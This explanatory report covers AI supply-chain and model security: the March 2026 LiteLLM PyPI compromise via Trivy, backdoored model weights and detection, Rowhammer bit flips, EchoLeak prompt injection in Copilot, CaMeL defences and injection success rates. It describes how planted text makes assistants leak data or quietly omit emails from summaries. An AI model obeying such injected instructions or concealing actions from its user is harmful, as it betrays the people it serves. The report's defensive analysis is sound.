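LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. The versions, which LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, contained code that stole passwords and access keys. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that compromises widely used developer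 and security tools.

### How LiteLLM lost control of its releases

The attack came through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack back to late February, when an intruder exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a powerful access token. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, began replacing its credentials on 1 March, but took several days and didn't cancel all the old ones at once. According to an advisory in GCVE, a public database of software vulnerabilities, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new credentials.

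On 19 March, TeamPCP used the surviving access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also moved 76 of the 77 tags on one Trivy component. A tag is a label such as "0.34.0" that points to a particular version of the code, and anyone who controls the project can usually point it at different code. Build pipelines set to use an old, familiar version therefore received malware.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses that let the malware reach the company's publishing credentials. LiteLLM's pipeline didn't specify which version of the Trivy scanner to install, ran all its steps in a shared environment, and stored the credentials there permanently. The scanner could therefore read them, although it didn't need them.

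Accounts differ on how the poisoned LiteLLM releases reached PyPI. In an early report, LiteLLM suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the releases to a token exposed through Trivy. The security company CloudSEK wrote that the poisoned build itself had published them, but later told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts describe different stages of one attack. The final stage was most likely a direct upload with stolen credentials, because FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) found no matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub project.

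### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and most later accounts repeat this. PyPI says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes before the first user report and another 1 hour 12 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package.

PyPI's figure of 152 minutes is much more believable than 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that people and programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would be 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but it counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. Normal traffic over 152 minutes would produce about 258,000 installations. The malicious downloads are 46% of that, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version automatically.

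The number of downloads is not the number of victims, since a build pipeline may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

The malware was discovered because of a mistake in its code. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in one of LiteLLM's own files and ran only when an application loaded it. Version 1.82.8 added a file called litellm_init.pth, which Python processes every time it starts, even if the program it is running doesn't use LiteLLM. The code in this file started a second copy of Python, which processed the file again and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch, whose code editor had installed LiteLLM because a plug-in needed it. Without the mistake, the malware could have run for much longer before anyone noticed.

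PyPI received 13 reports from users. Hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and the project owner's account closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's accounts. The project's own page was therefore a poor source of warnings for users. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* credits the security researcher Rami McCarthy with publishing the details of the malware within hours and connecting LiteLLM's pipeline to the Trivy attack.

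If downloads arrived at a steady rate, about 56,000 came after the first report, while PyPI was still reviewing it. PyPI can quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted people report it, and did so with telnyx, another package compromised in the same campaign. But that quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, longer than for LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine evidently saves little time if the reports that trigger it arrive late.

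### Who was harmed

The malware searched each machine for cloud passwords, database passwords, and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers and applications use to access AI models. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. On groups of servers managed with Kubernetes, a common tool for running large services, it tried to give the attackers lasting access by installing a program on every machine. Deleting LiteLLM didn't remove that program or cancel the stolen keys.

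Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, told Fortune (2026) it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had exposed some of their data. FutureSearch reported minimal damage and no leak of user data.

In August, CloudSEK published a much larger figure. It had obtained details of about 434,000 files taken by the attackers and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. These organisations are not confirmed victims of the malicious LiteLLM, and most of the files probably came from the Trivy attack. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that the attackers had collected files from 2,085 of them before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM appeared. The other 103, about 5%, first appear in the data on or after that day. Some of the 2,085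 may also have installed LiteLLM, but it can't have been their first exposure.

An organisation can be on the list without having lost a password. Volkswagen's entry, for example, has 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. The best-documented large loss came through Trivy, not LiteLLM. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

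### Controls that would have stopped the attack

Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the latest. Users who had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 never received the malware. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, was also safe because its developers had pinned its components. However, they had not pinned the scanner in their own pipeline.

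Pinning only works if nobody can change what the version name refers to. When TeamPCP moved Trivy's tags, pipelines that had pinned a tag still received malware, but those that had pinned a hash of safe code did not, because changing the code changes its hash. A lock file records the version and hash of every package an application uses, including packages that other packages bring in. These indirect packages matter because many people who received LiteLLM had never chosen it. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a command many programmers use to record their packages, saves versions but not hashes.

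Someone who made a new lock file while the malicious versions were available would have recorded the malware's hash as the correct one. A cooldown deals with this by refusing any release younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example, which is about 28 times as long as the malicious LiteLLM versions were available, so every user with that rule would have avoided them.

One drawback of cooldowns is that they delay fixes. In July 2026, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 stopped reusing stored prompts properly for some customers, whose daily spending doubled or tripled. The developers released a fix on 10 July, but a customer with a three-day cooldown would have waited until 13 July unless somebody overrode the cooldown. Automatic update tools such as Dependabot skip the cooldown for security fixes by default, but this fault wasn't a security flaw.

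The other drawback of a cooldown is that it depends on somebody else finding the problem first. The FutureSearch engineer discovered the malware by installing it, and if everybody waited three days, the first crash would come three days later. Researchers who scan new packages without waiting reduce this risk, but PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and an attack like this one hides in an update to an established project, so updates need scanning too.

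| Control | Used by LiteLLM's developers | Used by their customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning with hashes | Would have kept the bad Trivy out of the pipeline | Would have kept an earlier, safe LiteLLM |
| Three-day cooldown | Probably would have kept the bad Trivy out | Would have stopped the attack |
| Limited credentials | Would have kept the publishing passwords from the scanner | Malware runs but finds less to steal |
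| Proof of which pipeline published a release | Would have made the direct upload look suspicious | Stops the attack only if the installer rejects releases without proof |
| Component inventory | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it, but shows which machines to repair |
| Model formats that cannot run code | No effect | No effect |

Limiting credentials would have been the best fix at the source, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad version of Trivy. LiteLLM's developers have since separated testing, scanning and publishing, so that a compromised scanner can't read the publishing credentials. They also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, in which the pipeline requests a new short-lived token for each release, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one.

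Customers can also limit what malware finds by keeping credentials off servers that don't need them. For example, a server that only sends questions to a model doesn't need the password to the customer database. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys in the files from 157 organisations and Amazon cloud keys in the files from 321.

About half of the installations in those two and a half hours apparently didn't fetch the latest version, which is a rough measure of how much pinning helped. This is in one way better evidence than a laboratory test, since nobody knew the attack was coming. But the figure is for installations, not organisations, and PyPI estimated normal traffic from a weekly average.

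### Knowing what is installed

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a service with its version. It would have shortened the search for the malicious LiteLLM versions, though it would not have blocked them. At least five popular tools for building AI applications could install LiteLLM without the user asking for it. LiteLLM's developers published scripts, contributed by a user, that search the logs of old pipeline jobs for the two version numbers. An organisation with a complete inventory could have found the same information with one query.

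In May 2026, another attack compromised more than 170 packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, so LiteLLM's customers had reason to worry. Its developers could tell them that LiteLLM contacts Mistral directly and doesn't contain the compromised package.

An inventory is useful in a case like LiteLLM's only if it covers the tools that build the service as well as the service itself. Trivy was not a component of LiteLLM, so a list of LiteLLM's components would have omitted it. The inventory must also record temporary machines. Many pipelines create a server for one job and delete it minutes later, but any keys that the malware took from the server still work after it is deleted.

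The developers told users to replace every key on any affected machine. Aqua's experience shows that if an organisation issues new keys while an old one still works, the attacker may use the old one to collect the new ones. It is safest to cancel all the old keys before issuing new ones, although this takes the service offline for a while. In July, more than three months after the attack, the FBI was still warning that criminals were likely to use the stolen keys.

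### What a signature proves

To create a digital signature for a file, the developer combines the file's hash with a secret number called the private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. The signature doesn't show whether the file is safe or whether the signer was authorized to use the key.

A check of origin could have helped in March, because TeamPCP uploaded its two malicious versions directly, without going through LiteLLM's normal release process. If the developers had already been using Trusted Publishers, their genuine releases could have carried a record of the pipeline that published them. The malicious versions would have lacked this record, so a program that required it would have rejected them.

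After the attack, the developers began signing their Docker images. They also advised customers to take the public key from a fixed point in the project's history, so that an intruder who gains control of the project cannot just substitute a new key.

Seven months later, an attacker got into the release process itself. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. It stole credentials and could load tools for controlling a machine remotely. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the file. The developers acknowledged that their improvements after March had not prevented this attack.

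They replaced the signing key two days later, and in November they switched to signing without a stored key. An attacker can no longer steal a permanent key from them, but one who controls the pipeline can still use it to sign a malicious file.

A three-day cooldown would have protected customers both times, since the developers withdrew version 1.107.0 on the day it appeared. Comparing a release with its source code may also help. After the March attack, the developers checked that the contents of earlier releases matched the code in their GitHub project. Such a check can reveal malware that an attacker adds while the pipeline is building a release, unless the attacker has made the same change to the source code.

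### Model files

A model file can be as dangerous as a package. Pickle, the traditional Python format for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that downloads malware, so someone who opens the file just to look at the model may run an attacker's code. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged.

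Neither format would have protected LiteLLM's users, because the malicious code was in the package. Although many people save models in files ending in .pth, litellm_init.pth was a Python start-up file with no model in it.

A scanner for pickle files reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for dangerous functions. If it blocks a list of forbidden functions, an attacker can look for a dangerous one that isn't on the list. If it allows only approved functions, it will reject some harmless models that use unusual ones. When malicious files are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones, as with rare bad batches of data. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of good files raises about 100 false alarms for each malicious file.

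Safetensors removes the need for this kind of scan, but it doesn't show whether the weights have been changed or replaced. An attacker could retrain a model to favour certain products, save it as safetensors and upload it under a familiar name. Checking the file against a hash from the original developer would reveal the substitution, but not a backdoor already in the weights when the developer calculated the hash, such as one learned from poisoned training data.

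Detecting a backdoor means examining the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that prompts a language model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which such models tend to memorise in part, and then looks for fragments that act as triggers. The scanner needs access to the weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an API. It also works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, so one that makes a model write subtly insecure code in many different ways would be harder to find.

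The precision of error rates reported for detectors like this one depends on how many models the researchers tested, and poisoning or training many models is expensive. If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the detector would have to raise no false alarms on 299 clean models. An organisation that screens 500 models a year would get up to 70 false alarms at the higher rate and fewer than five at the lower one.

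### After the model has loaded

A server copies a model's weights from a file into memory before using them. A hash or signature check at load time doesn't protect that copy afterwards. The weights may stay in memory for weeks, and a hardware fault or an attacker can change them there without changing the file on disk.

Computers store each weight as a pattern of bits, each either 0 or 1. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction f. For ordinary values, the weight is

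(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary, and the fraction is zero. If the first bit of the exponent flips, it becomes 11110, which is 30. The weight is then 2^15, or 32,768.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.5005 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

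A model multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results. With an input of 0.3, this weight used to contribute 0.15 to the total. It now contributes about 9,830, which will probably swamp the other terms. With an input of 2, the result is 65,536, which is too large for the format to hold. BF16 has an eight-bit exponent, and the same kind of flip there turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

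An accidental flip is much less likely to do this than a deliberate one. Only one of a weight's 16 bits is the first bit of the exponent, and most of the others make a small difference. An attacker who can choose the bit will choose the one that does the most damage.

Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in memory the attacker has no permission to change. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows, and reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in the next. In the 2025 GPUHammer experiment, University of Toronto researchers did this to the memory of an Nvidia graphics card and showed that one well-chosen flip could ruin an image-recognition model. The attacker has to run a program on the same card as the victim's model, so the risk is greatest where several customers share a card. Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting memory.

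### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. A flipped bit makes some of the check bits disagree with the data, and the pattern of disagreement shows which bit to restore. With r check bits there are 2^r possible patterns. They must cover an error in any of the d data bits, an error in any of the check bits themselves, and no error at all, so

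2^r ≥ d + r + 1.

Correcting one flipped bit in 64 bits of data takes at least 7 check bits. An eighth lets the memory distinguish two flips from one, so the usual design adds 8 bits to every 64, or 12.5%. Larger blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. For example, 256 bits of data need only 10, or 3.9%. But the memory can still correct only one flip per block, and a larger block is more likely to contain two.

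This design corrects any single flip in a block and detects any two. Three or more may go unnoticed or cause the memory to "correct" the wrong bit. Some graphics cards keep the check bits in their ordinary memory, so turning on error correction leaves less room for the model, and reading and writing the check bits slows the card down. An operator that uses such a card only for its own models may reasonably decide that the protection against Rowhammer isn't worth the lost memory and speed. The case for error correction is much stronger if strangers can run programs on the same card.

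Error correction doesn't protect against changes written to memory in the normal way. If an attacker takes over the program that runs the model and writes a new weight, the memory calculates correct check bits for the new value. To catch this, an operator can hash the weights just after loading them and again at intervals. A check that needs less computation is to record the largest weight in each part of the model. A value of 32,768 where the maximum was 3 would be obvious, though an attacker could avoid this check by making many small changes.

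It also doesn't protect against a processor that calculates wrongly, since the memory will simply store the wrong answer. Engineers call this silent data corruption when no error message appears. Google and Meta have reported it in large training runs, in which thousands of chips work on one model. If each chip made such an error once in 1,000 years, a run on 16,000 chips would have 16 errors a year, or about one every 23 days.

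An error on one chip can affect the whole model because, during training, the system averages the weight changes calculated by each chip and applies the result to every copy. If a very large error makes the model's performance suddenly collapse, engineers will notice and can return to a copy saved before the error and replace the faulty chip. A small error looks like the normal variation in training, but engineers can look for it by repeating some calculations on a second chip and comparing the answers. Repeating every calculation would double the amount of computation, while repeating 1% would add only about 1% but miss most errors that happen once. Sampling is more useful for finding a chip that keeps making mistakes. If a chip gets one calculation in 1,000 wrong, a 1% sample will include a wrong one about once in every 100,000 calculations, which a busy chip completes quickly.

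## Instructions hidden in data: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker can also make an AI service act against its users by placing a prompt injection in an email or web page that the model will read. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the service's software, model file or weights, steal publishing credentials, or wait for a developer to train a model on the text.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can search the user's emails, chats and files to answer questions. On 11 June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw through which text in an incoming email could lead Copilot to reveal data it could read.

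Aim described EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, because the user didn't have to open a link or respond to the email. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, explained that Copilot scanned emails in the background, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, assumes instead that the employee at least occasionally asks Copilot a question, but in both accounts the attack needed only ordinary use of the product.

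### Report, repair and severity

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft that month. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered related problems in May. Gruss told Goldman that the repair took five months, which he considered very slow. He said it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May, which would make the repair time closer to four months. Customers had nothing to install, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

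Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rated it 7.5 (high). According to the GCVE record, both judged that an attacker could act remotely, without a password or any action by the victim, and could expose a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also judged that the harm could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

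No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of an attack on any of them, although Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk. An attacker could hide where the instructions came from, so a victim might not have noticed the attack. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on Microsoft, which runs the servers and is best placed to look for traces.

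According to *EchoLeak*, Copilot already had a classifier that checked inputs for injected instructions, a filter that removed some content, such as external links, from answers, and browser settings that blocked content from unapproved sites. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how the product behaved and found a way past all of these defences. Even if each barrier stops most attacks, an operator can't assume that the combination is safe, because an attacker with enough time can study them one by one.

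### Why models confuse data with instructions

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director there, on 8 December 2025. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the contents of the form to the database separately, so that the database always treats the contents as data.

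Language models have no such separation. The service joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved email into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. A label such as "untrusted email begins here" is just more tokens, so it can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email but can't guarantee that it won't. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruitment model to approve it. The lender would have the same problem if its model read applicants' letters.

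A model can't ignore every instruction in its data, either. Someone who asks an assistant to "do what Anna wants in her last email" needs it to follow Anna's instructions. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and it will sometimes judge wrongly.

### Training, classifiers and confirmation

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions and continue with the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses on a scale human testers can't match, so that OpenAI can fix them before wider release. Training doesn't require customers to give up any features, but it only reduces the chance that the model will obey an attacker.

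An input classifier is a separate program that examines text before the model reads it, so it can protect a model that the operator cannot retrain. However, David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary emails, so most of the classifier's alarms may well be false.

Asking users to confirm an action works best when they can see what the assistant is about to do. It wouldn't have prevented EchoLeak unless the software had recognised the leak as an action that needed approval. Users may also not know what to look for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. In a successful attack, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline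 as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

Most agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Frequent confirmation requests may create a similar problem, because someone who has approved fifty harmless actions in a day is unlikely to study the next one carefully.

### Limits on tools and data

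The software developer Simon Willison argues that this kind of leak needs three things: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* points out that Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, however persuasive the attacker's text is. For example, the lender could let a model read an applicant's letter but not other customers' files. A hidden instruction could still distort the summary of that letter, but it couldn't reveal anyone else's records.

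David C also favours fixed limits in ordinary software over attempts to keep all malicious text away from the model. He recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails a company can't search its files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading the stranger's email.

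This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop Copilot from comparing a customer's email with the company's price list. Many companies buy assistants like Copilot to combine outside messages with internal information.

Looser limits leave ways for an attacker to extract data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that restricts which programs an agent can use but allows it to send email. An injected instruction can then make the agent put confidential data in an ordinary-looking email. To catch this, the system has to track where each piece of data came from and where it is going.

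### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL in 2025 to do this. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program step by step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how they divide the work. A privileged model writes a plan based only on the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. The interpreter carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks the operator's rules before every use of a tool.

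Suppose a loan officer types, "Find the accountant's email address in this applicant's letter and send him our list of missing documents." The privileged model receives this request but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, extracts an address and sends the list there. The interpreter passes the letter to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the letter, then checks whether the rules allow it to send this list to an address from that source.

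A hidden instruction in the letter to send out the customer database has no effect, because the quarantined model can't send anything and the privileged model never sees the instruction. The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. This does little harm if the officer is only sending a list of missing documents. If she is sending the applicant's credit file, a rule against sending such files to an address taken from a letter will block the transfer.

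If its interpreter and rules are correct, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan or send data where the rules forbid, however the text is worded and however many times an attacker tries. A low attack success rate doesn't provide that guarantee.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that what the quarantined model reports is true. A hidden instruction could make the model state an applicant's income as £90,000 instead of £30,000, and the program would pass the false figure to the next step. CaMeL also doesn't protect against a bad rule. It would have stopped EchoLeak only if its rules covered every route by which data could leave, including the program that displays answers.

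The interpreter is also hard to build well. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features of that language make it hard to prove where data will go. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on repeated steps. In services with several agents, one agent can also pass an injected instruction to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines how to extend CaMeL to such systems.

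### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers have tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces with 70 tools, 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* finds it much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the agent to the tools a task needs, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. It describes the reduction in completed tasks as "comparatively modest".

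How many tasks CaMeL fails to complete for a particular operator depends on what its users ask for. CaMeL has trouble with requests like "deal with this email", where the right steps depend on untrusted text, because the privileged model has to plan without reading that text. If 5 of the 97 test tasks were like this and CaMeL failed them all, its success rate would fall by about 5 percentage points. In an office where a third of requests are like this, it could fall far more.

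*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss in usefulness will shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. This should reduce failures caused by bad plans, but a better planner still can't know what an unread email asks for. An operator could add a step in which the user reads the email and chooses what to do, but the assistant would then save less time.

### What the attackers knew

One large public test was a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no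 sign of it.

The attackers could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack, the tools the agent had already used, and the exact action they had to cause. A real outsider would rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack.

That description makes the models look more secure than they are. The rate includes attempts by beginners and rough drafts that participants abandoned. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging, and 12.8% of the submitted attacks succeeded, four times the headline rate. Attacks that caused harm but left a visible clue usually counted as failures. A skilled attacker who didn't care about leaving clues could well succeed more often than the average participant.

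Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse in another Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, more than nine times the rate against it in the competition.

### Current success rates

Later models have resisted prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, published in July with Claude Opus 5. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

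| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Anthropic had an interest in publishing a test on which its own models came first. But Claude Opus 4.5 also had the lowest rate in the public competition, where Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, so the advantage is probably real.

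Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. In May, according to VentureBeat, Gray Swan's adaptive automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. The two coding results don't show that the newer model was weaker, because the environments and attackers may have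 differed.

In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the 129 were a random sample of the tasks people give a browser agent, up to 2.3% of such tasks could be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

A perfect score can also mean that the test is out of date. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated common robustness tests, so those tests can no longer measure improvement. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers easily bypassed published defences by adapting to them, even though the reported attack success rate had been zero.

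### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic once reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 1% of attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this rate as a meaningful risk. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping the chance below 1% over those 100 attempts would require a success rate of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt.

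Real attempts aren't independent. The table compares measured results with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The tests differed, so the rows aren't directly comparable with each other.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
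| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measured rates are probably lower because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune and attempts on the rest succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will have succeeded on only 43% of all tasks. An attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable can target only those and succeed on 87% of them.

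Safeguards also help less against a persistent attacker. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, they only cut the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

An attacker can easily make repeated attempts by emailing everyone in a company. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, attacks on 1,000 employees would succeed twice on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86%. Identical emails would tend to succeed or fail together, but the attacker can vary them.

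Failed attempts give the operator a chance to notice an attack. David C expects attackers to need practice, so he recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and investigating failed tool calls. The operator can also limit how many messages the assistant will process from one unknown sender, although an attacker can avoid this limit by using many addresses.

### Whether the problem will ever go away

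David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and advises organisations to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell by nearly two-thirds. This large improvement is consistent with David C's view, because the model still has no boundary between data and instructions. CaMeL doesn't create one inside the model either, but puts a boundary around it, on the assumption that the model may still follow injected instructions.

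Some evidence also suggests that benchmarks make current models look safer than they are in real work. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, claims in *FrontierBreach* that attacks in its benchmark succeeded against leading models from every provider during long tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor benefits if customers are worried, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

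Gray Swan's competition has continued through 2026 with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, also describes a three-week public contest to attack agents running in production software. The contest's results should be more useful to operators than tests of a model alone, because attackers will also have to get past the software around the model.

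Researchers at the security company Varonis have found two more flaws in Copilot since EchoLeak. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes one from June 2026 that could expose emails and authentication codes. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another that Microsoft repaired in August. Both attacks used specially written web addresses instead of emails, so a repair aimed only at the EchoLeak email would not have stopped them.

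David C advises against using a language model if the remaining security risk is unacceptable. For the lender, whether the risk is acceptable depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it summarises letters for a loan officer who also reads the originals, an occasional successful injection may be tolerable. If it can approve loans by itself, even a 0.2% success rate is dangerous, because an applicant whose hidden instruction fails can apply again with a different one.

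## Legal duties: Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

Operators have mostly been free to decide which checks to run on an AI service and how much risk to accept, but a lender in the European Union will have less choice from 2 December 2027. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning uses and products in which a fault could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 10 covers data and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so together they address all three driving risks.

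### Who must comply, and when

The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A lender that builds its own scoring model is a provider, while one that buys a finished model is a deployer and has fewer duties.

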